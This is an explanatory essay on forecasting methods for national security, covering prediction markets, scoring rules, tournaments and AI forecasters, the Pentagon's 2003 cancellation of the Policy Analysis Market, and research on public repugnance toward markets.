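# Public repugnance and forecasting for national security: betting markets, tournaments and AI

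## How bets, polls and AI models turn judgments into probabilities

Forecasting for national security means estimating how likely wars, coups, attacks and other political events are. Intelligence analysts usually give these estimates in words. Researchers and some agencies have also tried methods that produce numbers: markets in which people bet on events, contests that score people on the accuracy of the probabilities they state, and, more recently, software that makes the forecast itself. Several of these methods have met moral opposition. The best-known case is the Policy Analysis Market, a market on Middle East stability that the Pentagon funded and then cancelled in July 2003, one day after two senators denounced it. Economists use the word repugnance for this kind of opposition, in which outsiders want to stop an exchange that the participants want to make. Whether the objections are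 sound depends a good deal on how each method collects judgments and how, if at all, it rewards people.

### Event contracts

An event contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if two warring governments sign a ceasefire by 31 December sells for 12 cents. A buyer risks 12 cents to gain 88. Someone who puts the chance of a ceasefire at 20 percent expects the contract to pay 20 cents on average, a profit of 8 cents, and so has a reason to buy. Someone who puts it at 5 percent has a reason to sell. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until nobody wants to trade further. People therefore read the price as a probability, here about 12 percent. A prediction market is a market in contracts like this one.

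A price can pool knowledge that no single person has. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of influenza, where doctors, laboratory workers and pharmacists each see a different part of an outbreak. In the ceasefire case, a diplomat may have heard that the talks have stalled, while a freight agent may have noticed that one of the armies has stopped ordering transport. Each can move the price by trading on what they know, without writing a report or persuading a superior. Pooling also reduces error. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) explains that mistakes people make independently tend to cancel out when a formula or a market combines their judgments. Shared mistakes cancel much less, so adding traders who have all read the same wrong news story does little to improve the price.

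The crowd may matter less than this account suggests. Gomez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* draws on evidence from 1.7 million accounts on Polymarket, a large online prediction market. About 3 percent of the accounts made steady profits and were responsible for most of the movement in prices towards the right answer. The rest accounted for most of the trading volume, and their losses funded the winners' profits.

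Reading a price as a probability requires assumptions. *The Regulation and Value of Prediction Markets* (Ozimek, 2014) lists two, that the market is efficient and that traders, taken together, care only about average profit and not about risk. Real markets depart from these assumptions, especially for unlikely events. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million Polymarket trades and reports that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent. A 5-cent contract that lost money at that rate would pay out about 4 percent of the time. The size of the bias is uncertain, because the loss shrinks to 6.3 cents when every contract counts equally and becomes a gain of 4.1 cents when related contracts are grouped by event. Coups and wars are rare in any given month, so contracts on them often trade at low prices, where a price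 of 12 cents is only a rough estimate of a 12 percent probability.

The other caution is that a contract's price applies only to the event as worded. Ozimek describes a contract on a country leaving the euro that paid out as soon as a government announced its exit, even if the exit itself came much later. A contract that required the exit to take place would have had a different price. Likewise, whether two sides will sign a ceasefire is a different question from whether they will stop fighting for thirty days.

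### How an automated market maker works

On an ordinary exchange, a buyer has to find a seller. That can be hard for many questions that interest an intelligence agency, since only a few people may know anything about, say, the loyalty of one country's army. Traders also have a reason to stay out, because one person's gain is another's loss and a careful trader will suspect that anyone willing to take the other side knows something. An automated market maker, a program that always offers a price at which to buy or sell, gets around both problems. Its operator pays a limited subsidy that gives informed people something to win.

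The most common version is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson invented. The program keeps count of the Yes contracts (Y) and No contracts (N) that traders hold, and calculates

C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

where ln is the natural logarithm and b is an amount of money that the operator chooses. A trader pays whatever the purchase adds to C. The price of the next Yes contract, which is also the market's current probability, is

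e^(Y/b) ÷ (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

In a new market where b = $100 and nobody holds any contracts, the price is 50 cents and C is $69.315. A trader who believes that the event has a 70 percent chance buys Yes contracts until the price reaches 70 cents. That takes 100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 84.7 contracts. C rises to $120.397, so the trader pays about $51.08, an average of about 60 cents a contract. If the event happens, the contracts pay $84.73 and the trader gains $33.65. If it does not, the trader loses the $51.08.

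The table compares that choice with stopping earlier or going further. The last column gives the profit that a trader who believes the probability is 70 percent would expect on average.

| Trader moves price from 50% to | Contracts bought | Cost | Gain if the event happens | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5 | $22.31 | $18.23 | $6.07 |
| 70% | 84.7 | $51.08 | $33.65 | $8.23 |
| 80% | 138.6 | $91.63 | $47.00 | $5.41 |

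The trader does best by moving the price exactly to the probability he or she believes is right. Chen and Pennock note that this holds for someone who trades only once. A person who can return later might push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then profit from correcting the price.

The operator pays the trader's $33.65. If a second trader then moves the price from 70 to 90 percent and the event happens, that trader gains $25.13. The operator has then paid $58.78 in all, the same amount a single trader would have received for moving the price from 50 to 90 percent. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proved that the operator's cost depends only on the opening and closing probabilities, however many people trade in between. The operator loses the most, 100 × ln 2 or $69.31, when the closing price is practically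 100 percent on the outcome that occurs.

An agency can therefore cap its spending on a question in advance. A larger b makes the price less sensitive to a single careless bet but increases the operator's possible loss. With b at $1,000, the same move from 50 to 70 percent would cost a trader about $511, and the operator could lose up to $693. Markets can also run on points or play money, and several such markets have forecast well.

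### Prediction polls, tournaments and AI forecasters

In a prediction poll, forecasters state their probabilities directly instead of trading, and a formula combines them. If one person says 40 percent and another 10 percent, a simple average gives 25 percent. More elaborate formulas give extra weight to recent forecasts or to people with good records. A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people or teams answer the same questions and are scored for accuracy. Many tournaments consist of prediction polls, but the organisers can also enter a market as a competitor.

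An AI forecaster is software that takes a question about a future event and returns a probability. It is now usually built on a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text. Some forecasters, like the models in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), answer from the question alone, while others, like the agents in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), first search for documents and read them.

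The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts from any of these sources. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Atanasov and colleagues use an older form that adds the squared gaps for Yes and No, so it runs from 0 to 2. Halving their figures for yes/no questions puts them on the 0-to-1 scale used here.

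Like the market maker, the score rewards honesty. If an event really has a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who says 70 will average 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90 will average 0.25, no better than one who says 50. The score also shows the benefit of pooling. In the example of 40 and 10 percent, if the event does not happen, the two forecasters score 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085, while their combined forecast of 25 percent scores 0.0625. The combined forecast also beats their average if the event happens.

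Scores for rare events can mislead. If coups occur in 2 percent of the cases in a tournament, a forecaster who always answers 2 percent will have an average score of about 0.02, which looks excellent, without knowing which governments are in danger. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* compares each model with a forecast that uses only the base rate, the share of similar events that happened.

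A related property is calibration. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) explains that when a calibrated forecaster says 70 percent, the event happens about 70 percent of the time. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, because a general who sees a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and loses may only have been unlucky. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 63,000 judgments by 1,894 officials, mostly military officers, from over forty NATO allies and partners. When they said that a statement had a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 58 percent of the time. These survey answers are evidence about officials' intuitions, not about finished intelligence assessments, which pass through colleagues and editors. Few agencies have the records needed to tell whether their finished assessments are better calibrated.

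### What an intelligence agency wants from a number

An agency wants an estimate that refers to a definite event and date, arrives early enough to act on, and can be checked later. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for US intelligence agencies, already requires much of this. Analysts must address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome clearly enough for others to assess accuracy afterwards. But the rules prescribe words for likelihood, each covering a range of probabilities. "Unlikely" covers 20 to 45 percent and "very likely" 80 to 95 percent. "Likely" covers 55 to 80 percent, so an event at 56 percent gets the same word as one at 79 percent.

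Readers may also interpret a word differently from its writer. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the odds of success at about 30 percent but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy thought this was encouraging. An older CIA survey asked intelligence analysts and policy officials to put percentages on 41 expressions of probability. They agreed fairly well on "likely" and "probable" but poorly on "possible" and "we believe", and the policy officials consistently gave lower figures than the analysts.

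Critics reply that numerical forecasts imply more precision than anyone has in world politics. Friedman and colleagues tested this by rounding 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to the nearest verbal category, including the categories that US agencies use. Accuracy fell consistently, so the finer distinctions had carried information. Most of the forecasters were volunteers outside government, and the result does not guarantee that a particular analyst can tell 60 percent from 65. Working analysts may also not want to make such fine distinctions. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalled that only a tiny share of thousands of assessments used even the official seven-step scale, and proposed four broader steps instead.

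ODNI also requires analysts to describe their sources, separate evidence from assumption and explain what would change their minds, and a market price of 12 cents includes none of that. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) accordingly treats forecasting as an addition to existing analysis, not a replacement for it. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, drew on interviews with current and former security officials. It recommended explicit percentages with context alongside them, and a platform that combines forecasts rather than a prediction market.

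### When an objection holds up

People who object to these methods may misunderstand how they work. A fair test of an objection is whether people who understand the design would still hold it. If they would not, the operator has a public-relations problem, which can be enough to end a programme, though better explanation could in principle solve it.

Under the logarithmic rule with b = $100, a subsidised market can cost taxpayers at most $69.31 a question. A legislator who objects that the cost could be unlimited would have to drop that objection on learning this, though they might still think the money badly spent. But someone who objects that a government should not invite bets on whether a named person will be alive at the end of the year may know the payout formula, the size of the stakes and the evidence on whether such bets endanger anybody, and still object.

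The second example matters because the test has to cover wrongs as well as harms. A harm leaves somebody worse off, but a wrong may not. A man who secretly reads his neighbour's diary and puts it back has probably done no damage, yet most people would say that he has wronged the neighbour. Proof that nobody got hurt therefore answers an objection about harm but not one about disrespect. For an objection about disrespect, the test requires a reason that still applies once people have the facts right. A vague dislike that remains after the explanation counts for less.

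When the facts are uncertain, correct information includes that uncertainty. Well-informed people can then disagree about the size of a risk, and an objection based on that risk remains unresolved until there is better evidence.

The answer may also differ by design, even when the designs are used to forecast the same war. An objection to private profit applies fully to a public market with large cash stakes, less to a market that awards points, and hardly at all to a poll of salaried analysts who receive only a score for their forecasts.

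## Why the Pentagon cancelled its forecasting market in 2003

The Policy Analysis Market (PAM) grew out of a small research grant. In 2000 Michael Foster, who ran the quantum computing programme at the National Science Foundation, persuaded the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, to pay for work on prediction markets. The fullest account of what followed is Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Hanson helped to design PAM and has defended it since, so his account needs checking against other records where they exist.

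DARPA asked for proposals in May 2001 and had chosen two firms by December. Each was to receive $100,000 for six months' work, and then one would get $750,000 for two more years. DARPA then found more money than it had expected and kept both. One firm, Neoteric Technologies, worked with professors at the University of Iowa. The other, Net Exchange, founded by the Caltech professor John Ledyard, brought in Hanson and David Porter of George Mason University, and later the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research business in the same group as *The Economist*. Net Exchange's project became PAM.

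DARPA eventually named the whole programme FutureMAP, short for Futures Markets Applied to Prediction, and in 2002 placed it in its Information Awareness Office. The office's head was John Poindexter, a retired admiral and a central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran.

### What traders would have bet on

Net Exchange wanted to cover the whole world. But paying traders required someone to judge how much instability each country had seen, and the Economist Intelligence Unit charged a high price for those judgements, so the team cut the list to eight countries: Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country and each quarter, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement. Other contracts would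 cover US economic output, world trade, US military casualties, Western casualties of terrorism and a few miscellaneous items the team had not yet chosen. Hanson put the total at about a hundred basic markets.

Looney, an economist at the Naval Postgraduate School, groups the contracts a little differently in an outside account, *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (2004). Besides the quarterly indices, Looney lists global indicators, such as regime change in Syria, and specific events, such as US recognition of Palestine, which the operators would add as situations arose.

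The most ambitious part of the design was the "what if" bet. Traders could forecast how a US troop withdrawal from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, how that would affect neighbouring countries, and how all of this would affect the price of oil. Looney reproduces an illustration from the PAM website that combines the overthrow of the Jordanian monarchy with the survival of the Iraqi regime through a month of hostilities. The prices, in cents, were as follows.

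| | Iraqi regime survives | Iraqi regime falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordanian monarchy overthrown | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Jordanian monarchy survives | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The market prices imply a 35 percent chance of an overthrow in Jordan. The chance is 30 ÷ 50, or 60 percent, if the Iraqi regime survives the month, and 5 ÷ 50, or 10 percent, if it falls. A trader who wanted to bet on Jordan only if the Iraqi regime survived could spend 30 cents on a contract that pays $1 if the regime survives and there is an overthrow in Jordan, and another 30 cents on six-tenths of a contract that pays $1 if the regime falls. If the regime fell, the trader would get the 60 cents back. If it survived, the trader would receive $1 if there was an overthrow in Jordan and nothing otherwise.

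The price of a bet on what would follow a policy shows which events tend to go together, but policymakers usually want to know what the policy would cause. If Washington would withdraw its troops from Saudi Arabia only when it expected unrest, the market would show a high chance of unrest after a withdrawal even if the withdrawal did not cause it.

With so many possible combinations, few people would trade any one of them. When Net Exchange had a dozen students trade on an early version for real money over a few days, they made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then ran laboratory sessions in which six traders had five minutes to set 255 independent prices, the number needed to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no events. An automated market maker that could handle combinations gave the most accurate prices, and the team spent most of its remaining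 money building a full-scale one.

That choice also fixed the stakes. Because the team had set aside $50,000 for the market maker's subsidy, individual bets could not exceed a few tens of dollars. (Looney gives a ceiling of $100.)

PAM was open to the public partly because a market inside the government would have had to move money between agencies according to how events turned out, which raised legal problems. In addition, no single agency wanted the project enough to host it. Neoteric's part of the programme was more private. The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) described markets in which 15 to 20 invited participants would estimate the chances of particular failures in national infrastructure.

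According to the PAM website, registration would open on 1 August 2003, trading would start on 1 October, and there would be at least 10,000 traders by the following January. Hanson says uncertainty about funding had already changed this plan. Under the new plan, trading would start on 1 September with a hundred testers, each given $100 by the team, and open to the public on 1 January 2004.

### Twenty-four hours in July

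Little of this was secret. Hanson's list of *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market* includes a television interview about "war futures" on 14 March 2003 and a front-page story in the *Chicago Tribune* three days later. The Department of Defense's report to Congress, sent on 20 May, explained FutureMAP with the example of whether terrorists would attack Israel with biological weapons in the next year, and described $1 contracts for and against an attack. In June, Net Exchange began to publicise its website. The company's president, Charles Polk, had put a faint sample trading screen in the site's background, with examples that included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack.

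The report covered FutureMAP, but Congress had demanded it because of Total Information Awareness (TIA), the main project of Poindexter's office, which would have searched very large collections of data for signs of terrorist plans. Critics saw TIA as a system for spying on Americans, and the Pentagon had already changed "Total" to "Terrorism" to try to calm them. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, had written a law that barred the use of TIA without Congress's approval. In mid-July the Senate went further and voted 95 to 0 for a defence spending bill that gave the project no money (Route Fifty, *Senate's defense spending bill strips TIA funding*, 2003). The House bill kept the money, and the White House opposed the Senate's ban. Negotiators from the two chambers still had to settle the matter.

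Late in the afternoon of Monday 28 July, Wyden and Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, held a press conference. In the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Dorgan calls PAM an internet casino and Wyden calls it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". They asked Poindexter to end the programme at once. ABC's evening news carried the story. In a written reply quoted by The Washington Times (2003), DARPA defended markets as a way to pool scattered information and said it would keep reassessing the programme before committing money beyond the current financial year. Dorgan said the Pentagon took the page with the sample contracts off its website within a couple of hours of the press conference.

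On Tuesday morning the *New York Times* put the story on its front page. Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader, read out the headline on the Senate floor and asked the administration to renounce its plan to "trade in death", according to the Congressional Record's *Trading in Death* (2003). At an Armed Services Committee hearing, Senator Hillary Clinton called the scheme "a futures market on death". The committee's Republican chairman, John Warner, then told the hearing that he had just spoken by phone to the head of DARPA and that they had agreed to stop the scheme, according to CNN Money's *Pentagon folds bets on terror* (2003).

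The Pentagon cancelled the market less than a day after the press conference began. In the news-agency stories that Hanson collected in *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*, Dow Jones reported Warner's announcement at 11.26 a.m. Washington time, and Reuters had confirmation from the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, at 12.19 p.m. Wolfowitz told senators that he shared their shock, though he also praised DARPA for being imaginative, according to the Sun Journal. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, issued a formal cancellation the same day. Hanson credits the announcement to the secretary of defence, but Warner, Wolfowitz and Tether made it.

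At a second press conference that Tuesday, Wyden and Dorgan asked for the rest of the office's work to end, and Dorgan wanted the people who had thought of PAM off the public payroll. By Thursday 31 July, news organisations were reporting that Poindexter would resign. He stayed on for part of August, and Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003) noted that the betting site TradeSports was offering odds on whether he would still have his job at the end of that month. In late September Congress abolished the Information Awareness Office.

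### False, true and arguable charges

Wyden said on the Monday that he had written to ask for details and received no reply, and that the senators were relying only on the website. Hanson complains that nobody from Congress asked the team, in the day before the cancellation, whether the accusations were correct or whether it could cut the parts that caused the most offence.

The government did not plan to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks, which was the central charge against the market. Hanson says so, and Looney, who had no project of his own to defend, thought such contracts were unlikely ever to appear. Assassinations were not on the official list of markets. Looney thought a typical question would have been something like how fast Saudi Arabia's non-oil economy would grow.

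But the Pentagon had done much to create the false impression. Its report to Congress had used a biological attack on Israel to illustrate the idea. After the press conference, DARPA did not point out that PAM dealt in quarterly measures of instability, and described the research as a way to predict and prevent terrorist attacks. DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), the release announcing the end of the programme, used nearly the same words. A senator who relied on official statements would have had little reason to withdraw the charge.

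Wyden also made a mistake that made the programme look better. He told reporters that losers would pay the winners and that the government, as far as he knew, would pay nobody. In fact, well-informed traders could have won the $50,000 subsidy, so public money would have helped to pay people for correct forecasts of American casualties, among other things.

Several other charges were true. The sample screen listed Arafat's assassination, the overthrow of the king of Jordan and a North Korean missile attack, and Daschle read out a price of 23 cents for the king's overthrow. The website said that taking part might be profitable for traders and that DARPA would not have access to their identities or funds.

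The most accurate of the serious charges came on the Tuesday, after the Pentagon had given in. Dorgan pointed out that people could have bet on how many American soldiers would die, at a time when soldiers were dying in Iraq (Federal Document Clearing House, *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon*, 2003). Hanson's own list of planned contracts includes US military casualties. Someone who fully understood the design could still have objected to the casualties contract, whereas much of the outrage at the Arafat example depended on believing that it was a real contract.

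Even that example had some basis in the plan. Looney's list of contract types includes specific events that the operators would add over time, and Hanson's includes miscellaneous items yet to be chosen. Polk used the assassination and the missile attack to illustrate this category. The team may well not have intended to offer such contracts, but neither account mentions a rule against them. The overthrow of a friendly government was closer still to the plan, since political instability in Jordan was one of the basic markets. Dorgan asked how the king would feel on learning that the Pentagon was taking bets on his fall, and a better explanation of the payouts would not have answered that objection.

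The senators' claim that terrorists could join in is harder to settle. The website asked for little more than a user name and a deposit, though Wyden acknowledged that DARPA might say it meant to admit only experts. The market would have started with a hundred testers and opened to the public within months. Even if terrorists had joined, Looney thought the betting limits made it highly unlikely that they could have earned much.

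Dorgan's prediction that the market would be nearly useless was never tested. Looney shared some of his doubt. He thought DARPA had oversold the idea by relying on the theory that markets absorb information almost perfectly, which many economists had come to question. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the share price of Morton Thiokol, which had made the faulty part, fell furthest among the main contractors, months before the official inquiry identified the cause. After the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, shares in the company that owned the Thiokol business again fell furthest, by about 11.7 percent, but suspicion soon turned to a part that Lockheed Martin had made. Looney expected PAM to work best on broad economic and political questions and much less well on imminent attacks, where there is little hard information and traders tend to follow one another. He still thought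 the idea worth keeping as an internal market for government analysts and a few invited outsiders.

### Did better-informed journalists like it more?

Hanson later examined whether the hostility came from ignorance. His paper *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market* (2005) compared the impression of PAM given by 396 media articles with six signs that an article was well informed: whether it mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge, how long after the outcry it appeared, its length, whether it was news or opinion, the publication's prestige and how often the publication came out. The better-informed articles were more favorable to PAM. Econlib (2005), an economics website, described the same pattern from casual reading, with scorn in the daily papers and more sympathy in publications that came out less often.

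The finding fits the headlines in Hanson's press lists. On 30 July the *Chicago Sun-Times* welcomed the end of a "harebrained" mission, and within a few weeks *Business Week* called PAM both an intriguing idea and a public-relations disaster. But Hanson was rating coverage of his own project, and the six signs may reflect more than knowledge. A reporter's first-hand source was often one of PAM's designers, who would naturally argue for the design. The journalists who returned to the cancelled programme a month later were also an unusual group, because many of them wrote for business or science magazines, whose readers are comfortable with markets and experiments.

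Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, attacked the idea in the *Los Angeles Times* on 31 July, two days after the cancellation. According to Looney, one of his objections was that terrorism futures would let a wealthy few insure themselves against attacks and leave everyone else exposed. Looney answered that the bets were too small to insure anyone against much. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, two economists who study prediction markets, published an article on the furor in the *Washington Post*, also on 31 July. Looney drew on it to point out that terrorists could already profit from their attacks by trading ordinary shares and oil.

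### Was it repugnance that killed the market?

The speed of the cancellation suggests that moral disgust was the cause, although PAM had other opponents. DARPA gave technical reasons. Tether asked whether a market could survive if the authorities used its prices to prevent the events that people were betting on, and whether adversaries could manipulate it. These difficulties were real, but DARPA had long known about some of them. In its own description of the programme, *FutureMap*, it had already written that the markets would have to withstand manipulation and pay people in a way that was "ethically and legally satisfactory to all sectors involved". Net Exchange had been running experiments on price manipulation from the start. DARPA stopped defending the research between Monday and Tuesday, although no new evidence about markets had emerged overnight. Tether said that he had reconsidered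 the difficulties "in light of the recent concerns".

Cost is an even weaker explanation for the cancellation. Wyden and Dorgan presented their campaign as a fight against waste, and in announcing victory Wyden contrasted the $8 million request with the needs of schools and fire departments. But that request covered all of FutureMAP over two years, and only $3 million of it was for 2004, in a defence bill of $368 billion. According to the senators, DARPA had spent about $600,000 on PAM.

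Poindexter's past made things worse. On the Senate floor, Richard Durbin asked whether this was the same John Poindexter as in Iran-Contra, and the *New York Times* titled its editorial on the affair "Poindexter's Follies". But PAM was not his idea. DARPA had chosen both contractors before the Information Awareness Office existed, and Hanson says he never met Poindexter. Poindexter had also kept his post through months of criticism over TIA, then lost it within days of the argument about betting. His record helps to explain why so few people defended the market, but not why the attack on it worked so much faster than the earlier attacks on his office.

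The fight over privacy is the most serious rival explanation. Wyden was reading the office's web pages because of that fight. The Senate's ban, printed in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), covered TIA and "any related information awareness program", and both Hanson and Wyden's office took this to include FutureMAP. PAM might therefore have run out of money in the autumn even if there had been no outcry. Tether may also have wanted to sacrifice a small programme to protect a larger one, since the Pentagon planned to spend about $54 million on TIA over three years, but this is a guess, and nothing in his statement confirms it.

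Yet the vote had not stopped PAM. Two weeks later, the team was still preparing to register its first testers, and the House and the White House were on DARPA's side. Privacy was also an odd complaint, since the market's operators had promised not to learn the traders' names. Wyden's main objection on 28 July was that betting on terrorism is morally wrong. He also called the evidence for such markets sketchy, but said that academic discussion of it missed this central point. He later told Government Executive (*Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, 2003) that discovering the betting site had given him an additional incentive to finish off TIA.

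Congress closed the office in September but, contrary to Hanson's account, did not end all of its research. According to the Congressional Record (2003), the negotiators allowed four groups of projects to continue elsewhere in DARPA. Two of them had appeared alongside FutureMAP in the office's organisation chart. Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment built computer models to predict when particular terrorist groups would attack, and Rapid Analytical Wargaming was to simulate future political and military events in a region. The 2004 budget request for each was more than twice the request for FutureMAP. DARPA had already cancelled FutureMAP before the negotiators acted, so they had no market left to save. But they did allow the Pentagon to keep forecasting terrorism using software rather than payments for correct predictions.

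## What people find repugnant and how it has been measured

The economists who designed PAM and the officials who funded it wanted it to open, but people who would never have traded on it shut it down. Roth (2007), in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, describes several dozen exchanges that follow this pattern, including those involving kidneys, surrogate motherhood, ticket scalping and horse meat. He lists prediction markets beside gambling and life insurance. He adds that a milder word than "repugnant", such as "distasteful" or "unprofessional", would suit some of them better.

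### When outsiders block a trade

In 1998 Californians voted by 60 to 40 percent to stop restaurants from serving horse meat. The voters wanted to stop other people from eating it, since they could avoid it themselves by ordering something else. The ban had nothing to do with hygiene or cruelty to animals. Killing a horse remained legal in the state and so, apparently, did selling its meat as pet food.

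Roth helps design real markets, and he wrote about repugnance because it kept interfering with his work. He argues that it limits a designer as firmly as technology does. In 2007 surgeons could not relieve the kidney shortage with transplants from pigs, and Roth thought a legal market in human kidneys might be just as far off, however clearly economists explained that it would save lives. By the same reasoning, an agency that wants a market on coups has to treat public aversion as part of the design problem, along with the subsidy and the rules for settling contracts.

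Disgust is often mixed with worries about side effects. Opponents of prostitution may dislike the sale of sex and also fear for the neighbourhood where it happens. Roth saw the same mixture in the reactions of July 2003, when Senator Barbara Boxer said there was something very sick about the proposed market and others worried that terrorists would trade on it. Evidence about who would have been allowed to trade could have answered the worry about terrorists but not Boxer's objection.

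Roth chose dwarf tossing as a case that involves little besides repugnance. In these contests, often held in bars, a large person pays to throw a small one. Legislators worried about injuries could have required helmets, but several governments banned the contests outright. A Frenchman with dwarfism who had made his living from them sued to overturn the bans. He won at first, lost on appeal in 1995, and then complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, arguing that dignity consisted in having a job. The committee sided with France, citing public order and human dignity. Both the French court and the committee accepted, in effect, that an exchange between consenting adults can wrong people who take no part in it.

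### What money changes

People often approve of an act when it is done for free and condemn it when somebody pays for it. Many admire a person who gives a kidney to a stranger but would be appalled if the same person sold one. Critics of lending long objected to the interest rather than the loan.

Kidney donation offers something close to a controlled comparison of reactions to exchange and to payment. A patient whose willing donor has the wrong blood type can swap donors with another such patient. In 2006 one issue of the *American Journal of Transplantation* carried both a report by Roth and his colleagues on a new kind of exchange in New England and a proposal to give donors benefits that included $5,000 for pain and suffering. An editorial attacked the payment on moral grounds, but the exchange drew no hostile reaction. Early in 2007 both houses of Congress passed bills to endorse exchanges.

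A prediction poll has the same aim as a prediction market but does not use a price, and a kidney exchange differs from a kidney sale in roughly the same way. Roth does not discuss prediction polls, but his account gives a reason to expect less hostility towards them than towards markets.

Removing money from an exchange does not always make it acceptable, though. When Roth's team designed a system for assigning children to public schools in Boston, one version would have let two families swap the priority that each had at a school because an older sibling already went there. Both families would have gained and nobody would have paid anything. The city rejected this version because it thought families should not be able to trade sibling priority.

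Roth groups people's fears about money into three kinds: that a price will turn something precious into an ordinary object, that payment will push the poor into accepting harm, and that an acceptable sale will lead to an unacceptable one. The second has little bearing on PAM, because its stakes were small, but the other two fit it closely. A running price on the overthrow of the king of Jordan treats his fate much like a commodity, and the sample screen with Arafat's assassination showed how easily a market in quarterly indices could extend to named people.

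Roth found no rule that predicts which exchanges cause an outcry. Dwarf tossing is illegal in many places, yet wife carrying, a race in which large men carry small women over obstacles to win beer, has a world championship. In 1990, with little public argument, Congress created a market in pollution permits. A year later, a World Bank memo caused an outcry by suggesting that polluting industries would be better located in poor countries.

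Roth's example from forecasting is PAM, which senators denounced while other prediction markets, including some on current events, were thriving. Roth calls PAM a market for terrorist events, as the senators had, so his contrast partly reflects how the markets were described, not just what kind of markets they were.

### Taboo trade-offs

Roth partly explains repugnance by citing a 1997 article on taboo trade-offs by the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later co-led the team that won a US intelligence forecasting tournament. In their account, different areas of life have different rules, and people recoil when someone applies market rules where they do not belong. A guest who offers to pay for dinner at a friend's house will probably not be invited back. Offering twice as much would not help, because the offence is treating the dinner as something with a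 price.

If people object to bets on war because they refuse to weigh deaths against money, supporters of PAM will often fail to persuade them by arguing that good forecasts might save lives. To these objectors, the argument sounds like another offer of the same kind, a benefit in return for accepting the bets. Roth describes a similar deadlock over kidney sales, where economists pointed to the patients a regulated market would save and many opponents declined to discuss trade-offs at all.

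The refusal need not be permanent. Roth quotes a member of a Chicago group on transplant ethics who thought that almost everyone feels repugnance in the first ten seconds after hearing about a market in organs. With more thought, some people came to favour the market, while others remained opposed for deeper reasons. This is one observer's impression of one profession, but it is consistent with Hanson's finding that better-informed articles were more favourable to PAM. It also suggests that discussion can leave some people with better-founded objections.

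### Rating fifty-one sales

Roth inferred repugnance from laws and public outcries. Leuker, Samartzidis and Hertwig (2021), in *What makes a market transaction morally repugnant?*, measured it directly. In two online surveys, 1,554 respondents judged 51 market transactions on 21 characteristics, including how much disgust a sale provoked, whether it harmed society and whether it affected the seller's dignity. The two groups gave very similar ratings. Selling brides, votes and the right to hunt endangered animals drew the strongest disapproval.

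The researchers found that five broader dimensions lay behind the ratings:

- Moral outrage combines anger, disgust, a lack of empathy with the people involved and a belief that the sale harms society.
- Need for regulation is the extent to which people want rules for the sale.
- Incommensurability is the sense that no sum of money can express what the thing is worth.
- Exploitation is the danger that the sale will take advantage of disadvantaged people.
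- Unknown risk covers dangers that the seller cannot foresee.

People can find two sales equally repugnant for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. In *What makes a market transaction morally repugnant?*, a summary for general readers from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Hertwig says that if the main cause is unknown risk, a government can reduce that risk and explain what remains. If the cause is exploitation, the government can protect vulnerable people. Explanation would presumably help less when people think the thing should have no price.

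A bet on a war would probably score high on outrage and incommensurability. Unknown risk applies poorly to such a bet, because the seller of a contract on a coup is only another trader. The people with the most to lose live in the country concerned and neither buy nor sell the contract.

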